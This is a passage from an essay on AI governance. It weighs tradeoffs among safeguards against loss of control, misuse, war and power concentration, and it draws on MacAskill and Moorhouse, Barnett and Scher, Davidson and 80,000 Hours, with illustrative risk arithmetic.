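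AI might also make promises between states easier to believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries that build a treaty into their automated armies, or let a neutral AI system enforce it. If this worked, it could solve the commitment problem that makes preventive war tempting. But an unbreakable agreement might last after both sides regret it. 80,000 Hours adds that a state could use threats to make others recognise its regime forever. Technology that helps two democracies disarm could therefore also protect a dictator from foreign pressure.

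### Where the safeguards conflict

Barnett and Scher compare four broad ways governments might respond to advanced AI, rating them on their own judgement. They favour a global halt.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
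| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

None of the four has a low risk of lock-in. That is plausible even for the halt, because an authority that could find and stop AI projects anywhere in the world would need extensive surveillance powers. If a small group captured that authority, it could exempt itself from the rules and become the only group with advanced AI. An agency run by several governments that watched one another would be safer than one with a single director.

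A national AI project is the clearest example of how safeguards can conflict. It could ease the race between a country's own companies, but it would put the best AI under the control of a few officials. It also wouldn't end the race with other countries, which might see the project as a bid for dominance and speed up their own work. Barnett and Scher expect such a project to reduce misuse by terrorists but increase the risk of war and tyranny.

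If a government merged the companies anyway, Davidson and colleagues would want courts, legislators and preferably allied countries to oversee the project, and several organisations to sell access to its AI. They cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent for sharing authority between countries. The United States and Britain promised in it not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. A similar agreement about military AI would make a domestic coup harder, because anyone attempting one would need a foreign government's approval or have to break the agreement openly. The agreement would work better if the ally had some physical control over the system, such as part of the key needed to run it.

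Using threats of sabotage to deter rivals conflicts with good security. Barnett and Scher think such threats can keep the peace only if AI projects are secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival states to see their progress and disrupt it. Forethought's researchers want security that can stop even a chief executive from tampering with a model. Much of that security would also keep out foreign spies and saboteurs, so a country that protected itself against a coup could look as if it were preparing to pull ahead of its rivals.

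AGI Rideout has the same effect, since resilient data centres are harder to sabotage. It also avoids depending on a threat of sabotage that might encourage a race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could block their attack, so the threat gives states a reason to hurry. Governments probably have to choose whether to rely mainly on resilience or on the threat. Resilience looks safer, because a mistake about a rival's progress would not oblige anyone to start bombing.

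Oversight can also shift the risk of a takeover from one group to another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of stricter government control over AI companies, which makes a takeover harder for a company head but easier for officials. This would be less of a problem if the powers went to a legislature and an independent regulator rather than all to the president. Warnings can also add to the risk, since people who think that everyone else is trying to seize power may try to do so first.

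The conflict over access is the hardest to avoid. If only one group has the most capable AI, nobody can check that group. If thousands of groups have it, one of them may use it to build a biological weapon. Suppose a sole holder has a 10% chance of seizing power, and that sharing the capability among *n* independent holders cuts this to 10%/*n*. Suppose too that each holder has a 0.2% chance of causing some other catastrophe with it. The combined risk is roughly:

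- 10% + 0.2% = 10.2% with one holder
- 1.4% + 1.4% = 2.8% with seven holders
- 0.2% + 10% = 10.2% with fifty holders.

With these invented numbers, sharing the capability with about seven groups is far safer than either extreme. If the capability were a hundred times less likely to cause another catastrophe, the best number would be about seventy groups. This supports the view of Davidson and colleagues that different capabilities need different rules. They would share strategic advice widely, giving the legislature and opposition parties the same quality of advice as the head of state. They would give powerful hacking tools first to people who protect important systems. They would have several government bodies supervise weapons research without sharing it widely.

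Better defences would make it safer to share AI capabilities more widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that detect new diseases early, and lamps that kill germs in indoor air. None of these would help anyone stage a coup. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. If they are right about biology, access to the relevant capabilities should stay narrow however good the other safeguards are, and the people with access need close supervision.

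### Whether concentrated control could be safer

80,000 Hours sets out the argument that some of these conflicts would disappear if one group controlled all advanced AI, but rejects it as a reason for complacency. According to the argument, a sole developer would feel no pressure to neglect safety. Great powers could no longer fight each other if one country held all the power, and terrorists would find it much harder to obtain dangerous AI.

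Life under such a regime might also be better than past dictatorships suggest. AI could create enough wealth for everyone to live comfortably if the rulers allowed it. Many dictators censor and torture people because they fear losing power, and a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to. The rulers might have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from building unsafe AI.

These benefits depend on the goodwill of people whom nobody could remove. 80,000 Hours argues that those willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and that good intentions may not last when breaking promises has no consequences. Ending wars between states would not end mass killing. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, mostly without fighting a foreign army. Even a kind ruler might make lasting moral mistakes. Many Victorians were confident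 in views that later generations found appalling, and those views could be corrected only because the Victorians had not made them permanent.

The argument also compares the present with a world in which one group has already won, and leaves out how that group would win. If competition between great powers carries a 1% chance of catastrophic war each year, the risk over 50 years is about 39%, and a bid for world control with a 30% chance of war might look worthwhile. But if arms control and better defences could cut the yearly chance to 0.3%, the 50-year risk would fall to 14% without anyone having to trust a dictator. 80,000 Hours argues similarly, without numbers, that regulation, international cooperation and technical progress could together reduce the other risks.

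A single authority could also come from agreement instead of conquest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that major powers might accept stronger global government to manage rapid technological change. Such a government could have a written constitution, courts and elected representatives. It might prevent war about as well as a dictatorship would, while leaving people some way to remove those in charge. They warn that its constitution could last extremely long, since a world government would have no foreign rivals and could use AI to preserve itself. The founders would need to let later generations change the constitution while making it hard for one faction to change it alone.
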